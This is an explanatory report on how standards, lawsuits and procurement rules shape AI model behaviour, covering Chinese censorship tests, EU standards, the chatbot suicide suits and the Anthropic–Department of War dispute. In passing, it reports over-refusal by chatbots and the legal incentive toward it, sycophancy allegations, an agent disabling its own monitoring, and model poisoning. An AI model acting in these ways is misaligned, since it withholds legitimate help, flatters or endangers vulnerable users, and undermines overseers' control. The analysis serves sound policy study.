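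China's pass marks may encourage stock answers, because a developer loses points when its model refuses permitted questions about the political system. An official-sounding answer avoids both refusal and forbidden content. Newer models may rely on such answers more. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) traces a shift from refusing to reframing in Chinese models that read images, using weights published between 2024 and 2026. Counting only refusals would make this shift look like a decline in censorship.

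### Running the weights somewhere else

A company outside China that downloads a Chinese model can run it without the developer's filters, but any restrictions trained into the weights remain. Their strength varies greatly, even between models from one developer. When Naseh and colleagues gave the 10,000 prompts to DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model than R1, through Microsoft's Azure cloud, it censored 13.4% of them. They had chosen the prompts because R1 censored them, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but it still shows that the two models were not equally restricted.

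DeepSeek also released six smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples to pass on R1's abilities. These models censored at most 0.3% of the prompts, probably because DeepSeek's examples contained few political questions. When Naseh and colleagues added just 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 training examples, the resulting model censored 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan, and its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed. A developer can therefore add a political restriction with very little data, or copy one by accident if it trains on another model's answers without checking them.

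A downstream company that holds the weights can also train the restriction away, just as it can remove the safety training discussed earlier. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics, and the new version showed no censorship on 10,000 test prompts. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), others removed most of the restrictions by editing or compressing the weights. But a company has to know about a restriction to remove it, and a start-up that uses a Chinese model to summarise contracts may never ask it about Taiwan and so never notice the censorship.

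### Harmonised standards in Europe

The EU's AI Act relies on standards most heavily for high-risk systems. These include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The Act requires providers of these systems to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. It leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards.

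The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write these standards. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them, and national standards bodies comment and vote. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Providers that follow the cited standard are then presumed to meet the requirements it covers, which is called the presumption of conformity. A provider may ignore the standard, but must then prove in another way that its system's accuracy is "appropriate".

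Providers of most high-risk systems assess their own systems. Providers of remote facial recognition may do so only if they apply harmonised standards or similar specifications from the Commission. Otherwise an outside body must assess the system.

The drafts cover risk management, quality management, data and bias, logging and human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and cybersecurity. Suppose a company uses a language model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Under the drafts, it would list the ways the tool could harm people, such as ranking women below equally qualified men. It would then choose a measure of that harm, test the tool, reduce the risk, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring after release. The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, would have the company record who is responsible for each step and how it controls changes and suppliers.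 The drafts mostly leave the company to set and justify how large a gap between men's and women's rankings is acceptable.

These standards affect alignment procedures only indirectly. The Commission requested them for high-risk systems, so developers of general-purpose models rely on the Code of Practice instead. The company with the ranking tool can test how the tool treats applicants and adjust its prompts, but it usually cannot see or change the preference data used to train the model. If the developer's documentation contains little about that training, the company may follow a sound risk process and still be unable to assess a major source of risk.

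### Why the standards ran late

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, a year before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025, which JTC 21 missed. Standards committees know how to specify a safe lift or plug, but they had little experience with risks to fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard, was the obvious starting point, but it covers risks to an organisation's objectives, while the Act covers risks to people. The committee therefore had to write much of the material from scratch. It also had to settle comments from many countries.

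In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC allowed a small group of experts to finish the slowest drafts, and allowed publication without the usual final vote if an earlier vote was positive. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The legal duties were due to apply in August 2026, when providers would have had no recognised way to show compliance.

The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that also brought the nudification ban, postponed the duties. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters its 'substantive enforcement' phase"), from the business outlet Yicai (2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, a delay of 12 months. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would act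 as their contact point.

A delay gives the committees time to finish, but it also lets more systems avoid the rules. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. A company with a ranking tool nearly ready for sale therefore has a reason to launch it before December 2027.

### Management standards from ISO and NIST

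Meanwhile, many companies use voluntary standards. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews that an organisation uses to govern its AI. An accredited auditor can certify a company against it, and Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. Certification is evidence that the company has a working process, but the standard doesn't set how often Claude should refuse a dangerous request, and certification gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

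The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It groups risk management tasks under four headings, "govern", "map", "measure" and "manage", and a 2024 supplement lists suggested actions for generative AI, such as testing for harmful bias. NIST does not certify companies, but the framework can acquire legal force when a statute refers to it. In Texas, for example, a company accused of violating the state's AI law can raise a defence if it substantially follows the supplement and found the violation through an internal review.

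*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) presents both sides of a dispute over whether rules of this kind change models at all. Christoph argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and attach thicker documents in Europe, because it has already done the expensive work of training the model. European privacy law was different because companies had to rebuild their data systems and then had little reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. Iradukunda thinks the Code of Practice has more influence, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a separate model for each market would cost too much.

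Christoph's argument seems stronger for management standards, which a company can satisfy largely with records and meetings. But a risk assessment sometimes uncovers a fault that the company then fixes for everyone. If the hiring company found that its tool ranked women lower, it would be unlikely to keep the faulty version for customers outside Europe.

### What each kind of standard can check

To check a model against China's 95% pass mark, an inspector can ask it 300 questions and calculate the share it refuses. Another inspector using the same questions should get nearly the same result. However, the 2025 standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. If they use the same questions for both, the model may score well only because it has learned those questions.

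The list of risks also leaves out much of what worries safety researchers. It covers only content, so an agent that deletes a customer's files or disables its own monitoring breaks none of the numerical limits. The 2024 document listed deception, self-replication and help with making biological weapons as risks for developers to watch for, but it set no test for any of them, and the 2025 standard drops the passage. The standard requires accuracy but sets no pass mark for it, so a developer that has to choose between a more truthful model and a safer score on the refusal test has an incentive to choose the safer score.

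European rules adapt better to different uses, because providers of exam software and surgical robots can each look for the harms that matter in their own field. But the rules are harder to enforce consistently. One company might accept a gap of two percentage points between men and women and another eight, each with a careful justification. An inspector can easily check that a justification exists but may struggle to prove it wrong. Numerical limits for a few common uses, such as hiring, would help, but the committees would have to make a political decision about how much discrimination is acceptable.

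Companies have a large role in both systems. Of the 41 drafting organisations listed in the 2025 Chinese standard, 23 are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, whose models and services feature in the studies above. The rest are mostly universities and research institutes, along with state bodies such as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. None is a consumer or human rights group. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, found that more than half the members of Europe's JTC 21 also came from companies or consultancies. Trade unions and consumer groups can take part in JTC 21's work, but only the national standards bodies vote. Taking part also means years of unpaid meetings, which a large developer can afford more easily than a charity.

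TC260 publishes the Chinese standard online for free, while European standards bodies normally sell theirs. In March 2024, however, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had to release four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety, to two non-profit groups, because such standards form part of EU law.

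## Injury lawsuits and consumer-protection duties

A company can read a technical standard before it launches a model, but in an injury lawsuit a judge or jury decides after the launch whether the company should have built, tested or described the model differently.

Most chatbot lawsuits combine claims of negligence, design defect and failure to warn. Negligence means causing harm by taking less care than a reasonable company would have in the same position. A design defect is a flaw in the product's plan that affects every copy and makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Failure to warn means not telling users about a risk that the maker knew or should have known about. Plaintiffs can often bring the last two claims under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness.

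In California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are, a plaintiff can prove a design defect in two ways. The first is to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* take this approach, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The second is to show that the design caused the injury. The company then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, and a safer alternative that it knew about and could afford counts heavily against it.

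A developer's earlier decisions therefore become evidence. The Raines' amended complaint of October 2025 alleges that OpenAI's written rules on self-harm required the model to refuse in 2022, directed it to stay in the conversation in May 2024, and by February 2025 no longer listed suicide among prohibited subjects. Seven suits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (MLex, *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*, 2025). If a company publishes every version of its behaviour specification, plaintiffs can search a dated record of its decisions.

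Some courts also let plaintiffs use later fixes as evidence. US federal courts do not let them use a later repair to prove negligence or a defect, but California's ban is narrower. Its Supreme Court held in 1974 that the ban does not cover strict liability, so plaintiffs there may be able to show a jury the safeguards that OpenAI has added since 2025.

### Garcia: is a chatbot a product?

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent ten months talking to chatbots on the company's Character.AI app. Garcia argued that the app's design made software pass for a person. Its characters stammered, appeared to type, and often insisted they were real.

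In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output and that the app was not a product. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case continue in May 2025. She held that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but found that it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech, and she declined to decide that question at this stage. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

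That line is easy to apply to a missing age check but much harder to apply to preference training. Using a reward model that favours affectionate answers is a design choice, but it affects only the words the chatbot produces.

Conway also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the underlying technology and supplied computing tailored to the start-up. If so, Google could be liable both as the maker of a component and for aiding the start-up's wrongdoing. Liability for aiding requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and Conway found it plausible that Google had such knowledge, partly because its employees had studied the dangers of LaMDA, an earlier chatbot model. A company's safety research can thus help a plaintiff prove what the company knew. This gives lawyers a reason to discourage such research, although a company that never looked for an obvious danger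 could face a negligence claim.

At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway's order established no facts about the app. Character.AI and Google had settled with Garcia by January 2026, and no jury heard the case. In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, which gives plaintiffs more reason to sue a wealthy supplier like Google.

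### Raine and the cases that joined it

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. OpenAI responded in November that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for years before using it, according to the filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that the company also blamed his misuse of the product.

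Both counts could be accurate, in which case the dispute is over whether a referral is enough if the conversation continues afterwards, and whether a different response would have saved him.

In February 2026 a San Francisco Superior Court judge grouped the Raines' suit with 11 others and stayed all 12 until a trial judge took over (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI had supported the grouping and the Raines had opposed it. Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the plaintiffs, filed four more suits in October and expects them to join the group, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT is defective.

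The plaintiffs' circumstances affect which safeguards could help. Five of the first eight suits are death claims, and the Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages in them as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Parental controls and age checks could not have helped the three adults. One of the October suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. His family alleges that months of philosophical conversation persuaded him that life was suffering (Tech Justice Law (2026)). A detector that looks for explicit statements of intent might have flagged nothing until very late.

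Other rulings from 2026 are mostly procedural. In April, a federal judge let a suit over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, proceed alongside a similar state case (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). The same month, a San Francisco judge kept an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give his chat logs to the woman suing the company (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). That order directly imposed a safeguard before any finding of fault, but it applied to only one account.

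The claims also now cover new subjects. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A woman's suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University would extend the duty to people who never used the chatbot. OpenAI replies that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). California's suit against OpenAI over a break-in by the company's agents is a public enforcement case.

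### Companion-chatbot laws and the EU directive

Some legislatures have set duties in advance. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that give human-like answers and can sustain a relationship with a user. An operator must have and publish a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material and remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

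New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts, but the state's attorney general enforces the law. It requires reminders for adults as well as minors.

These statutes mix content rules with process duties, and their reach depends on which products count as companions. SB 243 exempts customer-service bots and some game characters and voice assistants. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are pressing states for wording that would exempt some of their main products. Some duties also apply only if the company "knows" a user is a minor, and a company that never estimates ages can more easily claim not to know.

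The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems that run in the cloud, and allows claims for medically recognised psychological harm. If a company refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The company can also be liable for introducing a defect in an update or failing to supply a necessary safety update. Developers therefore have reason to keep good records of training and testing, and to continue testing after release.

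The directive's preamble excludes mere information, which raises Conway's problem again. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave a horseradish poultice on for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot that gives the same advice is software, which the directive covers, but the harm comes from information, so European courts will have to decide whether the exclusion applies.

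### What developers changed

Clinicians write the rubrics that developers use to train models to respond to distress, as other professionals do for their own fields. The rubrics describe how the model should react to different signs of risk, for instance by acknowledging the feeling, asking about immediate safety and suggesting a person to contact. The clinicians then grade sample answers against them.

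Tests of single messages miss failures that develop over a conversation. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the safety training degrade. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single high-risk requests but in 86% of multi-turn test conversations. In a harder test, Anthropic had models take over partway through real conversations in which older models had sometimes answered badly. Opus 4.5 responded well 73% of the time, and the earlier Opus 4.1 did so 36% of the time.

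Age prediction is meant to identify minors who have not given their true age. OpenAI's system uses signals such as account age, the times of day when someone is active and usage patterns. If the prediction is uncertain, the system applies the protections for teenagers, and a misclassified adult can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. Parental controls require a parent and teenager to link their accounts. The parent can then set quiet hours, and may receive an alert if OpenAI's reviewers see signs of acute distress.

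| Date | Change | Relation to lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces crisis pop-ups and stricter models for minors | Same week as Garcia's suit; the company described the work as continuing |
| Early August 2025 | OpenAI reports rubrics for long conversations, built with more than 90 physicians | Three weeks before the Raines sued |
| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | Promised on the day the Raines sued |
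| October 2025 | OpenAI retrains GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians | After Raine, but extends earlier work |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | After several suits; the company cited regulators' questions and news reports |
| December 2025 | Anthropic publishes its distress tests and a self-harm classifier | Coincided; Anthropic was not a defendant in these suits |
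| January 2026 | OpenAI introduces age prediction in ChatGPT | After Raine, but also as SB 243 took effect |

Parental controls have the clearest link to a lawsuit. OpenAI announced them in a post that cited "recent heartbreaking cases" and launched them within five weeks. But press coverage of Adam Raine's death might have prompted them even without a lawsuit. The clinicians' rubrics came before the Raines' suit, so they cannot be a response to it, although OpenAI already knew by then that Character.AI had been sued.

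OpenAI's decision to predict users' ages had too many possible causes to separate. The company announced the plan on 16 September 2025, the day that bereaved parents testified in the US Senate and five days after the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from chatbot companies. Similar work at Anthropic, the closest comparison, suggests that some of these changes would have happened without an injury suit against the developer, though fear of one may still have contributed.

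### Did the changes work?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. It estimated that another 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

The retrained GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's desired behaviour 91% of the time in a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5. Clinicians who compared answers found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the retrained model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated that poor responses on this subject had fallen by 65% in real traffic. None of these figures measures whether fewer people came to harm. The 91% score measures agreement with OpenAI's own standard, because the company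 chose the test conversations and defined good behaviour. Experts differ on what counts as a good answer, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Outside testing from the same period was less encouraging. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs to two OpenAI models. It judged 53% of GPT-5's answers harmful, against 43% of GPT-4o's. This is a good reason not to assume that a newer model is safer. It cannot refute OpenAI's later figures, because the group tested GPT-5 before the October retraining and used OpenAI's developer interface, which lacks some of ChatGPT's protections. An independent test of the same model before and after retraining would be much better evidence of whether the retraining worked.

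### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose that 0.15% of a service's users are in crisis in a given week. A detector catches 95% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Both percentages are assumptions, and optimistic ones. Among a million users:

- 1,500 are in crisis, of whom the detector flags 1,425 and misses 75;
- 998,500 are not in crisis, of whom it flags 1%, or 9,985.

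The share of flags that are correct is

1,425 / (1,425 + 9,985) = 12.5%

Only about one flag in eight is correct, because people who are not in crisis outnumber those who are by 666 to 1. For half the flags to be correct, the detector's specificity would have to rise to about 99.86%. False alarms also make prevalence hard to measure. This detector would flag 1.14% of users, more than seven times the true share, so the accuracy of OpenAI's 0.15% estimate depends on how well its method excludes false alarms.

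Liability affects where a developer sets the detector's threshold. Suppose engineers make the detector more sensitive, so that it catches 99% of people in crisis but clears 95% of the rest. It finds 60 more people per million users and wrongly flags another 39,940. That is about 666 extra false alarms for each extra person found, and about one flag in 35 is correct.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of each error. If a missed case costs the developer L and a false alarm costs it c, the developer saves money by intervening whenever the probability p that a user is in crisis satisfies

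p > c / (c + L)

If L is 1,000 times c, the threshold is about 0.1%. Since 0.15% of users are in crisis, a developer that knew nothing about a particular user would still intervene. Companies have other reasons to hold back, but the legal incentive favors intervening. A missed case may lead to a wrongful-death suit, while the people a false alarm typically annoys, such as a novelist, a nurse or a grieving widow, rarely have a claim worth bringing.

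False alarms can cause harm. Someone who wants to talk but gets a script and a phone number may stop confiding in anyone. Informing a parent can endanger a teenager whose distress comes from home, and a police visit can be dangerous too. In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND tested three chatbots on 30 questions about suicide, asking each question 100 times. Google's Gemini was the least likely to answer directly, and often declined even low-risk questions about statistics. That caution protects Google from some legal claims but withholds public information from students and worried relatives.

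Critics also object to the lawsuits themselves. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred Garcia's suit, as it had barred similar claims against other media for decades. The free-speech group FIRE objects in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that Conway analysed the First Amendment issues only cursorily. Goldman writes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins such as Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope, or that such suits may eventually "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

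Defenders of liability can reply that negligence law requires reasonable care, not a perfect detector, and that a plaintiff must also prove that the failure caused the injury. A developer also has options between ignoring a user and raising an alarm. Much of the clinicians' work teaches a model to answer an ambiguous message well, perhaps by asking what the user means, which does little harm to the seven wrongly flagged users. The developer can reserve more drastic steps for cases with stronger evidence. If a second check were as accurate as the first and made independent mistakes, about 93% of the cases that passed both would be real, though the number missed would rise from 75 to 146. In practice, both checks would probably wrongly flag many of the same dark jokes and song lyrics.

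This reply is convincing for gentle interventions but weaker for calls to parents or the police, where a mistake can do serious damage. It also depends on juries judging the detector by its overall performance. In a trial over one death, jurors see the case the developer missed but not the thousands of false alarms that a stricter setting would have caused.

SB 243 could strengthen the bias because, from July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, but not how many were warranted. In the example above, the more sensitive detector would raise the count from 11,410 to 51,410 per million users. The higher count would make the company look more diligent, even though the detector would find only 60 more people in crisis.

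## Government purchasing conditions

A government that wants AI models to behave differently can pass a law like SB 243 or buy only from developers that accept its terms. Buying is usually faster. The US Supreme Court held in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the federal government may choose its suppliers and set its terms much as a private company can, so a president or cabinet secretary can often change those terms without a new vote in Congress. A developer that dislikes the terms can decline to sell.

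Government purchasing terms can affect people who never deal with the government, because developers train one expensive model and sell it to nearly all their customers. When an agency wants different behaviour, the developer can give that agency its own system prompt, train a separate version, or change the shared model. Anthropic offers national security agencies dedicated models called Claude Gov, but a separate version is worth its cost only for a large customer. Suppose one costs $20 million a year to train, test and maintain. A developer with $100 million a year in government sales would probably pay for it, while one with $5 million would have to stop selling to the government or change the model that all its customers use.

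### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It sets two principles for the large language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

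A contracting officer needs more detail to check a model for "objectivity". *Preventing Woke AI* left that detail to the White House budget office, OMB, which issued memo M-26-04 in December 2025 (*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025)). *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) calls OMB's earlier memos on AI "intermediate instruments", because agencies need such instruments to turn principles into procedures.

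Under M-26-04, a vendor must give the agency at least its acceptable use policy, a model or system card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. An agency that wants more can ask about pretraining and post-training, system prompts, the vendor's own bias tests, and changes that other companies made to the model before reselling it. OMB advises agencies against demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

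Compliance is material to a vendor's eligibility and payment, and an agency can terminate the contract if the vendor doesn't comply (Fiddler AI's *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI*). Under Trump's order, a vendor that fails to fix the problem in a reasonable time must also pay the cost of removing its model. A knowingly false statement that is material to payment can bring triple damages under the False Claims Act, so a vendor may risk more by misrepresenting how it trained its model than by scoring badly on a bias test.

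Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the OMB memo as in force. The memo excludes some models, including those that a contractor uses only incidentally, for its own administration (Mondaq, *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*). Hickok (2026) criticises OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for requiring little scrutiny of existing contracts.

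Both criticisms seem fair, because OMB set no pass mark like China's 95%. The exception for judgements that users can readily find weakens the neutrality principle further. A developer could argue that publishing its behaviour specification satisfies the exception, even if the specification contains a contested view. In practice the rule mostly regulates process, although its title suggests that it regulates content.

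### Measuring political bias

Anthropic published its test, *Measuring political bias in Claude*, in November 2025. It has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A typical pair is a request to explain why Democratic healthcare policy is better and a matching request about Republican policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of answers on whether they were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the tested model refused.

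Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. With this many pairs, chance can move a score near 95% by about a percentage point either way, so the gap between the two Claude models means little. A model can get full marks for even-handedness by writing two equally one-sided essays, so the score doesn't show how often it acknowledges opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%.

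Anthropic graded its rivals' models with its own model, Sonnet 4.5, which could have favoured Anthropic. It therefore repeated the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual cases, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another on 85%. This makes crude favouritism unlikely, but both models could have learned the same bias from similar data. Anthropic also published the prompts and grading instructions so that others can repeat the test. The test covers only American politics and single exchanges.

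OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) looks at how a model reacts to a user's own slant. Its staff wrote about 500 prompts, putting each of 100 topics in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 then scored the answers from 0 to 1 on five faults:

- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's slant;
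- stating political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side;
- refusing without good reason.

GPT-5 scored about 30% lower (better) than OpenAI's earlier models, OpenAI reported. Charged liberal prompts reduced the objectivity of answers more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias. ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so that rate could still mean up to 250,000 such answers daily. The test's main weakness is that OpenAI defined the faults, wrote the prompts and supplied the grader.

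In the best-known independent test, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) instead had about 10,000 Americans judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions (*Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*). Participants saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the questions as left-leaning, and they rated OpenAI's models the most slanted. Prompting a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. The study predates GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it cannot confirm or refute the companies' later scores.

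Perceived slant is also an imperfect measure of what the order requires. If most Republicans think an accurate answer about climate change leans left, a developer can make the answer seem more neutral only by making it less accurate. Paired-prompt tests have a similar problem, since equal treatment scores better even when the evidence favours one side. An agency that applied both of the order's principles would have to decide which takes priority in such cases, and neither company's test helps it decide.

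The goal of neutrality predates the order. OpenAI's first Model Spec, in 2024, told models to take an objective point of view and not to try to change anyone's mind. However, both companies published their tests within four months of the order, while OMB was preparing its memo. The prospect of federal sales may well have encouraged them to measure neutrality and publish the results.

### Anthropic's two contract bans

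Vendors could satisfy the neutrality order mostly by providing documents. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to drop specific limits on how customers may use Claude.

The facts below come mainly from the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic relaxed many of its usual terms for them, such as those against offensive cyber operations, but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, and the monitoring software on Claude Gov could neither report to Anthropic nor block an answer.

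In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth required similar wording in the Department's AI contracts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that legislators had written surveillance law before AI changed what surveillance could do. The Department maintained that a vendor should have no veto over lawful military decisions.

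On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. In March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, so two courts heard the dispute.

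### Two rulings

| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Measures | Designation under § 3252; Trump's ban across agencies; Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings | Exclusion of Claude from the Department's supply chain |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
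| Reason the court found for the measures | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Outcome | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the Department, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin held in the California case that § 3252 covers sabotage and similar hidden acts by an adversary, not open insistence on contract terms. By the time she ruled, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could access a deployed model and was arguing instead that the company might poison a future version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

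Lin was unpersuaded, because a deployed Claude model is static and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Department and its cloud providers test and can decline to install. The government also cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. Lin noted that the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem once it learned of it.

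Lin also distinguished the government's power as a buyer from its power as a sovereign. The Department may choose another vendor, but ordering all agencies and contractors to cut ties with a company goes further than that. Lin found, on strong evidence, that the motive was to punish Anthropic for criticising the government in public. An internal risk memo written in support of the designation listed Anthropic's conduct "through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. A day after the formal designation, the memo's author emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin set aside the designation and Hegseth's order to contractors, and barred the agencies from carrying out Trump's ban. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his own authority.

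In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252, but that the 2018 act is broader. It covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority's definitions, neither of which requires a bad motive: to manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow".

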